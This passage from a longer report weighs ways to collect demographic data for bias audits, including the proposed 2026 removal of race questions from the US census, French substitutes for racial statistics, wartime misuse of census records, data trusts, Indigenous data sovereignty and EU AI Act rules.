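|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better questions | Includes people with several identities or an unlisted one | Creates small groups, which analysts can merge | Breaks when the wording or sorting rules change | Strong if answers match a protected class |
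| Skin-tone measures | Shows differences in color within a race, but nothing about gender | Good, because analysts can look for a trend along the scale | Good with instruments, weaker with human raters | Useful for claims about color, which US and British law protect |
| Categories from the people affected | Can reveal groups nobody thought to list | Poor, since most people don't mention any particular trait | Poor if each survey produces new categories | Weak unless a category matches a protected class |
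| Groups learned from segregation | Can reveal unnamed groups, but only from recorded features | Needs detailed data on many people | Poor, since groups change when people move | Untested and easy to dispute |
| Training without labels | May help unnamed groups, but doesn't show which | Needs no labels, but may miss very small groups | Offers no group figures to compare | None without a separate audit |

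The standard categories do best in the last two columns, largely because laws and past records already use them. A worker who sues for race discrimination needs figures about race. Evidence that a hiring program rejects people who don't see themselves as "math people" would support a discrimination claim only if it also showed a disadvantage for a protected class, such as women.

An agency can also keep an old measure alongside a new one. If it asks a sample of people both versions of a question, it can estimate how much of a change in the results comes from the wording. Comparing results over time is harder with FHIBE, because the images of people who withdraw are to be replaced. Two developers who test their models a year apart may be using slightly different photographs, so they should report which version of the dataset they used.

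For most audits, asking better demographic questions is the easiest improvement to justify, because the answers can still be converted into the standard categories. Skin-tone measures are worth adding for cameras and medical devices, and open questions like "Who am I?" can suggest what else to test. Training without demographic labels is most useful where nobody can safely collect them, but the developer still needs some labeled data, perhaps from volunteers, to check whether it worked.

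## Should group data be recorded at all, and who should control it?

To check their models for bias, developers need group labels, which usually means someone has to ask people for their race or gender and store the answers. Some critics object to governments classifying citizens by race at all. Others fear that a government or company could misuse the records. Civil-rights lawyers reply that nobody can prove discrimination against a group without data on its members. Americans are now having this debate about their census.

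### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On September 10, 2026, the Census Bureau proposed two sets of rules for the next census. One would exclude noncitizens without a green card from the count that divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The other would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The census has never asked directly about sexual orientation, but it has recorded race in some form since 1790.

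In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau argues that the census has only one constitutional purpose, which is to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. It says the count therefore "should be colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort it. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Bureau also gives two practical reasons: a shorter form could encourage more people to respond, and existing government records reduce the need to ask.

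The government would still have racial data, because the Census Bureau could take it from those records and keep asking about race in other surveys. But the Bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the census would go back to ascription. Civil-rights advocates object that officials would then decide people's race without asking them.

Nearly 150,000 comments had arrived when the comment period closed on November 2, and most opposed the rules, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The opponents included 153 House Democrats, 26 senators (one of them a Republican) and more than 200 advocacy groups, while 45 House Republicans wrote in support. An outside analysis of 52,424 of the earlier comments found that 86% opposed them. These figures don't measure public opinion, because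 they count only people who felt strongly enough to write.

The Bureau must send Congress its list of question topics by April 1, 2027, and the exact wording a year later. It had not issued a final rule by mid-November. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects it to adopt the proposed rules almost unchanged, though it might restore race and ethnicity to show that it had considered the comments. If anyone reverses the rules, he thinks it will most likely be the next administration. Because that administration takes office in January 2029, the Bureau would have little more than a year to redesign and test its forms.

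### Why a government might refuse to ask

The color-blind argument is based on equal citizenship. If the law should treat people as individuals, officials should not ask every household its race, and asking teaches people that race is an official fact about them. Someone can hold this view and still accept that discrimination is common. Governments could punish employers who discriminate, send matched pairs of applicants to catch them, and direct help to poor people or poor neighborhoods without keeping racial totals.

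In 2003, Californians voted on Proposition 54, which would have stopped state and local governments from classifying people by race, with exceptions for medical research and some other purposes. Its sponsor was Ward Connerly, a businessman who had led a successful campaign against racial preferences. Public-health groups campaigned against the measure because they thought the medical exception was too narrow. About 64% of voters rejected it.

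The history of official categories gives some support to the argument against recording group data. Their boundaries are often arbitrary, and an official label such as "Hispanic" can become an identity. The political scientists Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh compared census forms from many countries and found that countries whose censuses asked about ethnicity were more likely to have ethnic conflict. But governments may also be more likely to ask about ethnicity where groups are already in conflict, so it is hard to tell how much the question contributes to it.

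The Bureau's version of the argument is weaker than Connerly's. Race is irrelevant to dividing seats among the states, but so are age and sex, which the proposed ban doesn't cover. The government would also still be classifying its citizens by asking about race in other surveys, and a consistent color-blind critic would want those questions to end too.

Policy may be moving toward recording less group data. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, describes a parallel proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers, which cover roughly 50 million people.

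### What lawyers and health officials would lose

Census figures helped to create the legal doctrine of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black workers challenged a power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The Supreme Court cited the 1960 census, which showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court ruled that an employer can't impose a requirement that excludes many more Black applicants unless the requirement is related to the job. Without figures broken down by race, the workers would have had trouble showing that the diploma rule, which never mentioned race, kept Black people out.

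Civil-rights groups make the same point about voting. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organization, says it needs reliable census data to investigate complaints and to bring and win voting-rights cases. The ACLU (2026) warns that the proposal would eliminate data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

Supporters of the change can reply that the American Community Survey would still ask about race. That survey could supply a statewide figure like the one in *Griggs*, but it reaches only about 3.5 million addresses a year and publishes nothing for individual city blocks, which mapmakers use to draw voting districts. The Bureau also adjusts the survey's results to match population estimates by race, and those estimates start from the census. Without new census data on race, the survey would depend on a baseline that became less accurate every year.

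Health statistics have a similar weakness, because death rates are calculated by dividing deaths by population. Suppose 60 of a county's Black residents die of a disease in one year, and the rate for white residents is 500 deaths per 100,000. If the county has 10,000 Black residents, their rate is 600 and officials will notice a gap. If officials use an outdated estimate of 12,000, the rate appears to be 500 and they see no gap.

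The Bureau partly concedes the problem. The senators' letter, published in *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026), quotes the agency's filing as saying that the proposal "deteriorates the accuracy" of death, cancer, poverty and unemployment rates. The quotation refers to the whole proposal, so it doesn't separate the accuracy lost by dropping race from that lost through the new rules on noncitizens. BISG, the method that infers race from surnames and addresses, would also have to rely on aging census tables.

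#### Native Americans and the census

Tribes and other Native Americans filed many comments, including one from the National Congress of American Indians. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that eliminating the questions would harm Native American rights and funding. Some federal programs, such as housing grants to tribes, use census counts of American Indians and Alaska Natives in their formulas.

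The race question also helps show which groups the census undercounts. A follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had missed 5.6% of American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations. The Bureau could calculate this only because it had recorded race in both the census and the survey.

The color-blind argument fits American Indians badly. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a federal hiring preference for members of recognized tribes was political rather than racial, because tribes are governments with their own relationship to the United States. The census, however, records how people identify rather than tribal membership, and far more people identify as American Indian on the form than are enrolled in a recognized tribe. A tribe's own roll is a better record of who is a member, but it can't show how Native people outside the tribe are faring.

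### How researchers study discrimination in France

France already does much of what critics who favor color-blind policies recommend. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion", and its census doesn't ask about race. A 1978 law forbids organizations to process data on people's racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of discrimination may use objective data but can't be based on race or ethnic origin.

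French researchers therefore use several substitutes:

- **Birthplace and nationality.** *Trajectories and Origins*, a national survey, asked about 27,000 people in 2019 and 2020 where they and their parents were born and whether they had experienced discrimination. The census itself began asking about parents' birthplaces in 2025.
- **Names.** In a study published in 2021, researchers answered about 2,400 job advertisements with invented applications. Recruiters were 31.5% less likely to contact applicants with North African-sounding names than equally qualified ones with French-sounding names.
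- **Observation.** In 2009, Fabien Jobard and René Lévy reported on more than 500 police stops at busy places in Paris, where observers had noted what everyone looked like. The police stopped people who looked Black about six times as often as people who looked white, and people who looked Arab nearly eight times as often.

Birthplace data can reveal differences in health. France's statistics office compared deaths in March and April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, with the same months of 2019. Deaths rose by 22% among people born in France and 114% among people born in sub-Saharan Africa.

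The substitutes work less well for later generations. A Black Parisian whose parents were also born in Paris looks the same in a birthplace table as a white Parisian, even if landlords treat the two differently. The Covid-19 figures counted the French-born children of African immigrants with everyone else born in France. Experiments with names can still detect employers who discriminate against them, but can't measure their wealth or how long they live. For the same reason, an auditor in France can test a hiring program by changing names, but would struggle to find out whether it makes more mistakes about real Black applicants.

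France's refusal to collect official racial statistics has not made it less discriminatory. In 2019, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 97 hiring experiments from nine countries and found the most discrimination against nonwhite applicants in France. The missing data are probably not the main reason, though, because Germany doesn't collect these statistics either and was among the countries with less discrimination.

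### When the records reach the wrong people

The best-known American misuse of census data happened during the Second World War. The 1940 census recorded "Japanese" as a race. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau produced tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each area, in some cities down to the block. The army used the tables to plan the removal of about 120,000 people to camps. About two-thirds were American citizens, and a question about birthplace would not have identified most of them.

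The tables contained no names, so the Bureau could say it had kept individual answers confidential. In March 1942, Congress weakened the confidentiality protection. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau's director apologized in 2000 for the agency's part in the internment.

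Congress has since restored the confidentiality of census answers. But it had lifted that protection within months of the attack, so people who answer the census today have to trust future governments as well as the present one. The 2026 proposal increases this risk because, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026), the Bureau is considering a question about immigration status. For someone who could be deported, disclosing that status may be more dangerous than disclosing their race.

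Andrus and Villeneuve describe similar dangers in data that companies collect to make their algorithms fairer. Some of these dangers affect the person who gives the data. An employer might use the record to discriminate, or an organization might use it for something the person never agreed to. Andrus and Villeneuve cite PATTERN, a tool that the US government built in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and suggest rehabilitation programs. In March 2020 the government told prison officials to use it in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic, though its data was never intended for that purpose.

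Collecting group data can also harm people who never shared their own. A company that knows the race or immigration status of some users can look for patterns in their behavior and use those patterns to find others like them. Refusing to share data therefore offers little protection if enough similar people have shared theirs. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

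Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about who decides what the figures mean. Insurers, for instance, persuaded many people that it is fair to charge members of a higher-risk group more, an idea known as "actuarial fairness". A company that collects demographic data privately can choose a definition of fairness that its product already meets. It can also present a system that shouldn't exist as merely biased, then announce that it has fixed the bias.

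The table compares these risks with two kinds of safeguard. Technical privacy here means anonymizing or encrypting the data, and shared control means letting the people it describes help decide how others use it.

| Risk | Does technical privacy help? | Does shared control help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns a person's race or sexuality and uses it against them | Yes | Yes |
| An organization uses the data for a new purpose | Partly | Yes |
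| Data on some people exposes others like them | Partly | Partly |
| The categories misrepresent people | No | Yes |
| A company chooses a convenient definition of fairness | No | Yes, if the group has technical expertise |

Surveillance critics are right that privacy technology alone isn't enough, as the wartime tables show, but their argument is weaker as a case for recording nothing. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves note that early in the pandemic, American states and cities often failed to record patients' race, which hid how badly Covid-19 was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities.

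### Who could hold the data?

People are more willing to disclose sensitive facts when they trust the organization asking. Few LinkedIn members have told the company their race or ethnicity, but 94% of people answered a voluntary question about their religion in the 2021 census of England and Wales. A company can't easily earn as much trust as a statistics office has, so voluntary disclosure works best for organizations the public already trusts.

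A third party can hold the labels instead. In 2020 Airbnb began a project with the civil-rights group Color of Change to find out whether hosts were rejecting guests because of race. An outside contractor, which had no access to guests' accounts, judged their race from first names and photographs. Perceived race suited the purpose because hosts see the same names and photographs. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as white. The company then made it easier for guests to qualify for bookings that hosts don't have to approve. The project shows that a company can measure a racial gap in booking rates without attaching a race to anyone's account, but Airbnb chose the test and published its own results.

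Northern Ireland has had a regulator in charge for longer. Since 1990, employers above a certain size have had to record whether their workers are from the Protestant or Catholic community and send the totals to a public body, which can require changes. The system began while armed groups were still killing people because of their religion, so the law made the records confidential. Catholics' share of the monitored workforce rose from 35% in 1990 to about half by 2020. Part of the increase came from a growing Catholic share of the population, and the 1998 peace agreement probably also helped. Still, the case shows that a state can collect dangerous information for decades and use it to enforce a law against discrimination.

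#### Data trusts and cooperatives

Andrus and Villeneuve want the people whose data is used to have more say than these arrangements give them. In a data trust, people pool their data and an independent trustee decides who may use it. In a data cooperative, the members decide together. Either could set the categories, choose the fairness test, refuse a company's request or encrypt the data before sharing it.

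There is little evidence that these models work for fairness audits. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets its members choose which medical studies can use their data, so the basic arrangement is workable. But those studies can rely on volunteers, whereas an audit of a bank needs data on the people the bank judged. Poorer people might also give up more privacy than others if a trust paid for data. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that a company has no reason to deal with a trust unless a law or public pressure pushes it to.

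#### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in controlling their own data. One reason is a dispute between Arizona State University and the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon. From 1990, members gave blood samples that they understood to be for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and some of the findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to return the remaining samples and pay 41 members a total of $700,000.

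Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about them. In the 1990s, First Nations organizations in Canada adopted a version of it that claims ownership, control, access and possession. They have since run their own health survey, which reached about 24,000 people in some 250 communities in its third round, in 2015 and 2016. National health surveys often leave out people living on reserves, so the First Nations survey is good evidence that community control can produce data that a government lacks.

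Control over its data also lets a people decide who belongs. Andrus and Villeneuve describe tribes that collected their own data and rejected outside definitions based on "blood quantum", a person's fraction of Native ancestry. But a community can also use this power to exclude people. In 2007 the Cherokee Nation voted to remove citizenship from most descendants of Black people whom Cherokees had once enslaved. A federal court ruled in the descendants' favor ten years later.

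Tribal control of data is hard to copy for other groups. A tribe has members, elections and a government that can sign an agreement, but no body can decide for all Asian Americans or all nonbinary people. A data trust that claimed to represent either group would first have to show why anyone should accept its decisions.

### What European law now allows

European Union law treats some personal data as especially sensitive, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from using such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A lender could therefore break privacy law by using racial data to test its software for bias.

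The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for this purpose, but only for developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. An amendment in force since July 2026 extends it to other AI systems and models, and to organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The European Commission had proposed a looser test for some uses, but lawmakers kept the requirement that using the data must be strictly necessary to find or correct bias. An organization must also meet several conditions:

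- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access, and doesn't pass the data to other parties.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

These conditions address some of the dangers that surveillance critics describe, especially the reuse of data for new purposes. But they don't give the people in the data any say over the categories or the fairness test. The ban on passing data to others also makes it harder to use an independent trustee, who might be more trustworthy than the company under audit.

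The exception doesn't require anyone to supply the data, so a lender with no record of its customers' ethnic origin must still ask them or infer it. Inferring it doesn't avoid the rules, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name, has the same protection as a direct statement. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so a company can usually compare its error rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but comparing them for Black and white women requires the exception, explicit consent or some other legal ground.
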